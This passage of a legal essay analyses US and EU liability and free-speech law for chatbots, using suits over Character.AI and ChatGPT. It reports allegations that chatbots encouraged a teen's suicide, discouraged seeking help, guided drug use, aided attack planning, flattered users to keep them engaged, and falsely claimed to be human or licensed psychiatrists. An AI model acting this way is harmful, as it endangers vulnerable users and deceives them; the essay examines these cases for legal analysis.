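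In February 2024, a boy's parents took away his phone. Days later he found it and told the chatbot character he loved that he could "come home right now". The chatbot encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later. On its own, the last exchange could be mistaken for a love scene. A jury would have had to decide whether the company should have built a system that could recognise what he meant.

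In May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed, including the claims for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She reasoned on the negligence claim that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. The consumer-protection claim survived partly because some characters insisted they were real people and others carried labels such as "Psychologist". She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

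Google also had to stay in the case. Garcia alleged that Google helped to build the underlying model, supplied specialised computing, and knew from its own researchers that such models could be dangerous. Brittain's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* reports Google's reply that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app. The law professor Eric Goldman worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court's reasoning could make every company that supplies a model strictly liable for what other businesses build with it, but the order is narrower than that. Conway relied on Garcia's allegations of much closer involvement, and wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

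The ruling established only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Conway had refused to let the defendants appeal early, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### The mushroom guide

Product liability law developed around physical goods, such as cars and bottles, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. The most important precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 1991. Two people needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and ate wild mushrooms they had picked. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that a publisher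 has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

A provider can argue that a chatbot's answer, like the book's contents, is just information that the user chooses to act on. But the provider's own model composes the answer, whereas Putnam had neither written nor edited the book. A chatbot also responds to what a particular user has told it, while the book was the same for every reader. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared the charts to a compass, since both are technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

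These differences matter in a recent suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a printed handbook had contained a general table of such schedules, *Winter* would probably protect its publisher. But if ChatGPT worked out a schedule from one patient's dose and history, it acted more like a chart or a medical calculator. Plaintiffs would find *Winter* harder to avoid in a case about general statements, such as a chatbot's remark that some symptom is usually harmless.

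*Winter* does not bind California's state courts, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, though judges there may still follow it.

### Design and content

Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned flaws in the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged flaws included having no age checks and no way to report problems. Goldman calls the distinction between design and ideas illusory, because nobody can explain why the app was dangerous without discussing what its characters said. He would not treat online services as products at all.

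In suits about social media, courts have disagreed over whether platforms are products or services. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts a California judge who found Facebook more like a service with a federal judge who examined each platform's functions separately. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court as "a software-based service". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

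Looking at one function at a time works well for age checks, parental controls and memory of past chats, because a court can say what is wrong with these features without objecting to any idea the chatbot expresses. It works less well for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, which exists only in what the chatbot says. It still makes more sense to treat that tendency as design, because the provider produces it through training, can measure it across thousands of conversations and can reduce it for everyone. By contrast, a court may learn nothing about how the provider built the model from one bad sentence the chatbot happened to produce.

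Design claims often depend on showing that the maker could have chosen a safer design. National Law Review suggests that this will be difficult with chatbots, because nobody programs a particular reply and even developers can't explain exactly why a model produced it. But a claimant can compare models without understanding how they work. Peart and colleagues, for example, found that some models responded far better than others when signs of distress emerged gradually. That gap is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, though it can't show that the safer model would have saved a particular person. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

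### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it was "always validating". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

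OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also accused him of misusing the product, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, while the family's lawyer pointed to chats that allegedly discouraged him from seeking help.

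The hundred referrals help both sides, because they suggest that OpenAI had working safeguards but also that its system detected the danger a hundred times and continued the conversation. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are not a complete defence either. A victim's unusual vulnerability doesn't excuse a careless defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor in the death. But those earlier thoughts do make it harder to show that Adam would otherwise have lived.

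Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the link between an earlier wrong and the death. Many now ask whether the defendant could have foreseen it. California's Supreme Court made such claims harder in 1988, when it held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* that church counsellors without a therapist's licence had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to professional help. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has no such duty either. The Raines' best answer is that a chatbot that talks somebody out of seeking help has made the danger worse, rather than only failing to help, and people generally owe a duty not to make a danger worse.

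### What statistics can prove

A claimant must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. General evidence about risk rarely proves this in an individual case. Suppose a chatbot raises the risk of suicide among a group of vulnerable users by half. For every 100 deaths that would have happened anyway, there are now 150. The chatbot caused 50 of those 150, so the probability that it caused any particular death is about 33%. If statistics were the only evidence, every family would lose, including the 50 whose relatives died because of the chatbot.

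A chatbot would have to more than double the risk of harm before the probability that it caused the harm in a given case passed 50%. Nobody has measured how chatbots affect that risk, and they may even reduce it. Families therefore depend on transcripts, which can show a much stronger or weaker link in one case than the average suggests.

### The coordinated cases

Other families sued after the Raines did. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), in San Francisco Superior Court. There were about two dozen by July, when the claimants' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

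One judge, Ethan Schulman, can now decide the questions the cases share, most importantly whether ChatGPT is a product. He does not appear to have ruled on this yet. Even if the families win that argument, each will still have to prove what caused its own loss, and the cases differ considerably. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* describes a California suit against OpenAI in which parents allege that GPT-4o guided their son's drug use and tailored its replies to his history, whereas earlier versions had sometimes refused.

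One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and helped the boy schedule social media posts for after he died. If the transcript confirms the last allegation, OpenAI will struggle to argue that its system had no way to recognise the danger. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that, according to his father, "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" also came up 32 times in three sessions. The word count is much weaker evidence, since any conversation about Greek ethics would use those words.

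### When the victim never used the chatbot

Some of the victims never used the chatbot themselves. In August 2025, a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a related suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled on whether two courts could handle overlapping cases and did not decide who was to blame.

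The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that free-speech law does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

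OpenAI's argument about a warning is good under traditional law. People usually have no duty to control a stranger or to warn anyone the stranger might attack. California makes an exception for therapists. Its Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that they must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. But therapists have a limited number of patients and know them, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom no employee has met.

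The argument is weaker against the claim that ChatGPT helped with the planning, because that claim concerns what the product did rather than a warning the company failed to give. The result may depend on how much the gunman told the chatbot. A chatbot that tells someone when a building is busiest is answering an ordinary question, unless that person has already described a plan to attack the building.

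It is also unclear when a provider "knows" something. If software flags a threatening conversation and no employee reads it, OpenAI may argue that nobody at the company knew. A court that accepted this argument would give providers a reason not to review flagged conversations, but rejecting it outright could make them liable for every flag, even though most are false alarms. Under a negligence standard, courts can avoid both results by asking whether the provider had a sensible system for deciding which flagged conversations a person should read.

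### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument about causation by suing under consumer-protection law. They can often win by showing that a company made misleading claims about its product, without proving that the product killed anyone. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states share lawyers and that their filings share long passages of text.

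The states mainly allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They say the chatbot helped with violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. Iowa adds a count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. These claims are unproven, and nine state courts may now reach different conclusions about much the same conduct.

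Some of the alleged statements will be easier to challenge than others. A company may call its product "trustworthy" without promising anything a court can check. An age rating of 12+ in an app store is more specific, and parents use it to decide what to install. The states also complain that OpenAI pledged more computing power for safety research and didn't deliver it. A broken pledge is not necessarily a lie, so the states may need to show that OpenAI never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it.

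Clay Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gives other claimants a model to follow and shows lawmakers what they might prohibit. States can seek penalties and court orders that change the product, but they can do little for a bereaved family because penalties normally go to the state.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. OpenAI has invoked this law in the Raine case.

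Section 230 probably doesn't cover most of what a chatbot writes. It protects a company only for information from another "information content provider", which the statute defines to include anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When ChatGPT composes a reply, OpenAI's model creates the words. OpenAI could argue that the model only recombines what people wrote on the internet in response to what the user typed, but the same is true of a human writer who reads widely and takes requests. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said that it does not protect generative AI.

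Section 230 may protect a provider for some parts of a conversation but not others. If a chatbot copies a paragraph from a website word for word, the provider has a reasonable claim to protection for that paragraph. Section 230 may also protect Character.AI for the description of the supposed psychiatrist Emilie, because a user wrote it, but probably not for the licence number that the model gave.

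Claimants can also argue that they are suing over the product's design rather than its words. In 2021, a federal appeals court accepted this argument in a case about Snapchat's speed filter, which let users display how fast they were driving. The court held that Section 230 did not bar parents from suing over the filter, because Snap had designed it.

None of the leading injury cases has settled whether Section 230 covers generated text, but a related ruling is discouraging for providers. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations from its chatbot Bard (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later.

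### Proposals to change the law

Legislatures could settle by statute whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products under federal law. It would let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. States could keep stronger laws. Congress has not passed the bill.

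The model bill by Winters and colleagues goes much further. It too declares chatbots to be products, but one clause makes even careful providers liable for injuries without proof of a defect, which ordinary strict liability requires. A knife-maker, for example, is liable if the handle snaps, but not just because the knife is sharp. Under the model bill, a provider could be liable for an accurate answer about a medicine's side effects that frightened a patient into stopping treatment. The clause also covers providers that did not distribute the chatbot to the user, so it could reach a developer whose model another company had built into an app.

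The same clause also covers only injuries to users, which is oddly narrow. Suzanne Adams's estate would have to rely on the bill's broader statement that a provider must ensure its chatbot causes no injury, or on ordinary product liability.

New Jersey's version of the model bill, Assembly Bill A5607, was introduced on 5 October 2026 and cleared its first committee two weeks later, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. It is now before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

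The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Because providers replace their models so often, many Europeans will soon be using one that the directive covers. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

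The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company may then try to disprove it.

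Europe, however, has a case similar to that of the mushroom guide. An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from what counts as a product. The directive treats a chatbot as a product but leaves open whether a wrong answer is a defect. A provider will argue that the answer is information, and a claimant that it is a software malfunction.

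### Liability compared with fixed rules

Liability has an advantage over fixed rules because nobody has to predict the danger. No legislature would have listed sodium bromide in a statute, but a court could still consider whether a chatbot that recommended it was defective. Providers also have more reason to look for new risks if they expect to pay for injuries than if they only have to follow a protocol.

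The threat of lawsuits gives providers enough reason to adopt safeguards only if injured people usually win. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent ten deaths a year, and courts award $5 million for each death. Without the safeguard, the provider would owe $50 million a year if every family won. If only three in ten won, it would owe $15 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Families may not win because they never see the conversation, can't prove the chatbot caused the death, or don't want to relive the death in court. Very large awards could make up for this, but they would also make each case more of a gamble.

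Liability can also make chatbots too cautious. A provider may have to pay for a death its chatbot causes, but courts don't reward it for deaths the chatbot prevents. Chen and colleagues suspected that fear of liability explained why a hospital chatbot recommended tests freely but hedged its advice about medicines. A broad rule like the model bill's would encourage more of this caution, because a provider could no longer defend a useful answer by showing that it had taken care.

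Fixed rules are more predictable than lawsuits. A provider can look up how often New York requires a chatbot to remind users that it isn't human, but can't be sure whether California courts will treat ChatGPT as a product. Lawsuits are also slow, and providers have usually replaced a model by the time a court rules on it. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and the lawsuit over his death settled almost two years later, leaving the main legal questions undecided.

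Safety rules and lawsuits work better together than either does alone. In many states, breaking a safety statute helps to prove negligence, so a legally required crisis protocol gives judges a standard they would otherwise have to invent. Under the EU directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect. Following the rules should count in a provider's favour without protecting it completely, or companies would have little reason to deal with dangers the rules don't cover.

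Compensation is the best reason to keep liability, because fines rarely reach the people who were hurt. But a right to compensation helps them little if the provider can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months after agreeing to settle with Sewell's mother, and anyone who sues it now will have to wait behind other creditors for whatever is left. Legislatures could require providers of companion chatbots to carry liability insurance, as most states already do for drivers. Insurers would then have their own reason to ask how a chatbot responds to people in distress before covering it.

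## Free-speech limits on these laws in the United States

A court can strike down any of these laws that violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, even if the law might save lives. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to ban it, and courts apply it to damages awards as well as statutes. It does not restrict private companies, so a provider may train its chatbot never to mention suicide, but a state that requires this has to justify the requirement.

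### Whether a chatbot's words are speech, and whose

Software has no constitutional rights, so the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output only if a person or company has a right to it. That right could belong to the provider, which built the model, or to the user, who wants to read the output.

In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had barred similar suits over older media. In 1988, a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the Character.AI model's output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to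 receive the output. The case settled before the parties could argue again over whether the output was speech.

The free-speech group FIRE asked for an immediate appeal. It argued that putting words together to convey information is the essence of speech, whatever tool does it. It also warned that if chatbot output were not speech, the government could regulate it without any constitutional limit, and that early rulings on a new technology can influence later ones for decades. The warning about government power is serious, since a state could then fine a provider whose chatbot criticised the governor. But the government would have that power only if nobody had a right to the output, and Conway had already let the company assert its users' right to it.

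Providers also claim a free-speech right of their own. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supports this claim with a 1995 Supreme Court ruling that the organisers of a Boston parade had a right to choose who marched, even though they combined many voices and had no single message. In 2024 the Court similarly treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show, though Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the answer would change if a company left those choices to an AI.

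In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that the First Amendment does not protect what chatbots write. In his view, nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a chatbot replies. The provider is not the speaker, because it built the chatbot to produce almost any idea, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or agrees with. The user is not the speaker either, just as someone who asks a friend a question is not the author of the friend's answer.

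Salib's argument fits some replies better than others. Nobody at Character.AI wanted the psychiatrist character Emilie to invent a Pennsylvania licence number, so it is hard to say whose message that was. A refusal to help build a bomb is easier to see as the provider's message, because the provider wrote a rule about it and trained the model to follow it. Providers also take a risk if they claim every reply as their own expression, because Section 230 protects them only for information that somebody else provided.

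The users' right to receive information is easier to defend than the provider's right to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. Chatbot users could make the same argument about an explanation of their blood test, but they have much less interest in receiving a fake licence number. Courts will probably give chatbot output some protection on this basis, even if they never agree that the provider is speaking.

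A suit by Elon Musk's company xAI could have tested how far states may control what an AI system produces. Minnesota banned tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. In September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win on free speech. xAI has appealed. Even a ruling on the merits might have little bearing on chatbots, since the law concerns pictures of real people.

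### How strictly courts review a law

The outcome of a free-speech case often depends on how much the court makes the state prove. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI describe three tests, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that depend on what someone says, including most orders to say something | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
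| *Central Hudson* | Rules about commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, and no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosures in commercial speech that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny, but they uphold most disclosure laws under the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let the state require him to disclose this.

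The Court narrowed this easy test in 2018, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or cheap abortions. The Court held that this disclosure was not "uncontroversial". It also rejected a requirement that unlicensed clinics post a notice saying they had no licence, although the notice was true. The state had shown only a hypothetical risk that women would be misled, and the notice could have to appear in as many as 13 languages and take up more of an advertisement than the clinic's own message. A state that wants chatbots to carry a notice should therefore collect evidence that people are confused, and keep the notice short.

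Courts have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019, even though scientists disagreed about the danger. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of a notice that makes a product look harmful than of one that explains how it works. A notice that a chatbot is a machine explains how the product works.

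### Forced warnings and forced facts

Colorado's law on social media would have required platforms to give users under 18 a disputed warning about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. Platforms could do this with a pop-up, shown after an hour's use in a day or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeated every half-hour. The law set penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

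In November 2025, Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked this part of the law in a case brought by the trade association NetChoice (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). He considered the required warnings themselves, rather than the platforms' business as a whole, and concluded that they were not commercial speech. They were not advertisements, did not refer to a particular product, and would probably discourage young people from using the platforms, so the companies had no economic reason to give them. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. Colorado failed that test because it had other options, such as having the state itself give minors the information, according to the passage quoted in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog.

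Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit in December 2025. Forty-three states and the District of Columbia have asked the court to reverse the order, arguing that the law is justified even under strict scrutiny (Curley, 2026, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*). The court does not appear to have ruled. NetChoice has cited its Colorado victory in suits against similar laws in Minnesota (NetChoice, 2026) and New York (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). A suit filed in October challenges California's version (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*).

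Colorado's pop-up would look much like the reminder that New York requires from companion chatbots every three hours. The important difference is that New York's reminder states a fact no honest provider disputes, that its chatbot is not human. California's companion law requires providers to make a disclosure closer to Colorado's, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This is a judgement about harm, though a very cautious one.

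California had more success defending a law that requires companies to disclose facts. The law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their models' training data, including where it came from and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

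Bernal still declined to apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court had made little use of it outside misleading advertising. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute describes its brief supporting the law in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP, which also supports the law, expected a decision by the end of the year, but none appears to have come yet.

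Some lawyers fear that a win for xAI would endanger every AI transparency law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The danger is smaller for laws requiring notices that a chatbot is a machine than for those requiring reports about crisis referrals or safety tests. Companies that want to narrow *Zauderer* argue that it should cover only disclosures that prevent deception, which is the purpose of such notices.

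### Talk therapy as speech

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it much harder for states to defend rules about professional advice by saying, as they often have, that the rules regulate treatment, not speech. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. She used only conversation, not drugs or physical techniques. On 31 March the Court held 8–1 that the ban, as applied to her, restricted speech according to viewpoint, because it let her support a young client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one.

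Neither her licence nor calling the conversation a "treatment" made a difference. The Court described two situations in which a law regulates speech only incidentally. In the first, the speech is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, such as selling contraband. In the second, the law restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone burning a flag. Colorado's ban fitted neither. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, and SCOTUSblog reads the opinion as a strong hint that the ban will fail.

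*Chiles* leaves states some room to regulate professional advice. The Court kept the traditional exceptions for fraud and for factual disclosures in commercial speech. It also said licensing laws have traditionally concerned a professional's qualifications, not opinions. Illinois could therefore argue that its ban on therapy by chatbots is a rule about qualifications, since it applies whatever the chatbot tells the patient. But the Court noted that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976, so Illinois can't point to a long tradition of reserving therapeutic conversation for licensed people.

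Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence is more favourable to Illinois. In the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan's Arguments for "Relax[ing] Our Guard"* (2026), she agreed that Colorado had favoured one viewpoint, but wrote that a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a "different and more difficult question". Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined her, so the concurrence could support arguments in future cases but is not a rule that states can rely on.

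Colorado's lawyer accepted that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice that Chiles could not, a concession that could also matter for chatbots. A state that forbids a chatbot to explain something that books, websites and podcasts may explain invites the same objection, that it restricts some speakers but not others. The state would have to show that a chatbot is more dangerous, perhaps because it adapts its advice to the user and the user can't easily tell when it is wrong.

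The Court distinguished Colorado's ban from malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury. A critic on SCOTUSblog objects that many malpractice suits also punish pure speech, as when a therapist's questioning creates false memories of abuse, and that the Court did not properly explain why those suits are acceptable. The criticism is fair, but the distinction still gives states a reason to choose liability after harm over bans on particular advice. The distinction helps negligence claims more than it helps the model bill by Winters and colleagues, which requires no proof of carelessness.

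### Four rules compared

Suppose a state passed four rules for chatbots and a provider challenged all of them.

| Rule | Test a court would probably use | The state's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| State once, at the start, that the user is talking to an AI system | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Very good |
| Do not falsely claim a professional licence | The exceptions for fraud and misleading commercial speech | Best of the four, if the rule spares fiction |
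| Do not encourage suicide | Strict scrutiny, unless the encouragement is part of a crime | Uncertain, and dependent on the wording |
| Do not give substantive medical answers | Probably strict scrutiny | Poor |

The notice is true, short and about the product itself. The state can also cite the *RealityTest* survey as evidence that people get confused. A provider's best argument would come from Martínez's reasoning in the Colorado case. The notice is not an advertisement, and sellers have an economic reason to avoid it, as Luo's sales experiment showed. If a court accepted that the notice is therefore not commercial speech, strict scrutiny would apply.

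A law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, even if courts treated chatbot output as fully protected speech. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity. The Court treated the fundraisers' speech as fully protected, but added that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. A notice that the speaker is a machine discloses the same kind of fact. Requiring reminders every three hours is harder to defend, because the reminders are meant to weaken users' attachment to the chatbot and nobody has shown that they do.

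The ban on false licence claims is the safest of the four from a free-speech challenge. It doesn't force the provider to say anything, so the argument about *Zauderer* doesn't apply, and it takes no information away from users. Courts have sometimes limited title laws because the person using the title had a fair claim to it. Oregon, for example, lost a case in 2018 against a man with an engineering degree who had called himself an engineer without a state licence. No chatbot holds a licence, so its claim to have one is always false.

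However, the government cannot always ban a statement just because it is false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, partly because it applied even when the liar gained nothing. A state should therefore confine its ban to commercial chatbots and to claims that a user might believe. A rule that stopped a chatbot from writing a surgeon's lines in a play would be easy to challenge in court. Similar reasoning supports Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human more strongly than its broader ban on anything that "conflicts with" the notice.

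Banning chatbots from encouraging suicide is difficult because the ban would let a chatbot urge a user to live but not to die, and after *Chiles* that looks like a rule about viewpoint. Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* makes this point about a law that would stop therapists from advising suicide. A state has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but it must also show that its rule is narrow enough.

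Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled on a closely similar case in 2014. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of the state's law that banned "encouraging" and "advising" suicide, because they could cover general discussion of the subject. It upheld the ban on "assisting", which can include giving instructions. Massachusetts went further in 2019, when its highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had told her boyfriend to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide.

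These cases suggest that a state should forbid a chatbot from urging suicide or giving instructions for it when talking to a particular user who has shown signs of being suicidal. A student could still ask for a summary of the philosophical case for assisted dying. It is less clear whether a court would accept Georgia's broader word "normalizing".

A state can more easily defend a law that requires chatbot providers to take reasonable measures against prohibited replies than one that makes them liable for every such reply. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held booksellers liable for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that sellers would protect themselves by stocking only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. Liability for every prohibited reply gives chatbot providers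 the same incentive to block lawful ones.

The ban on substantive medical answers is the hardest of these rules to defend on free-speech grounds, because it would block true and useful replies, which users have a right to receive, along with dangerous ones. New York's S7263, as first written, had this problem. The state's best precedent is a 2022 federal appeals court decision upholding Florida's penalty against an unlicensed health coach who sold personalised diet advice. The court reasoned that Florida was regulating professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, but *Chiles* rejected that reasoning for talk therapy. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect laws on medical practice well beyond conversion therapy.

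A state could reply that restricting medical practice to qualified people has a much longer history than licensing counsellors, and that its rule takes no side in any medical debate. Kagan's concurrence gives that argument some support. But the state would still have to explain why less restrictive measures would not protect patients, such as a ban on false credentials, a duty to test for dangerous answers and compensation for people who are hurt.

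### How European law differs

European courts would judge these four rules under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to give and receive information but expressly allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for certain purposes, including the protection of health. Judges weigh the restriction against its purpose, and usually give governments more freedom to restrict commercial speech than political speech. A required notice or a ban on encouraging suicide would therefore be easier to defend than in the United States. A ban on medical answers could still fail. In 1992 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Ireland for stopping two counselling services from telling pregnant women about abortion clinics abroad, partly because the ban applied regardless of a woman's age, health or reasons for asking.

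## Whether the rules should protect adults as well as minors

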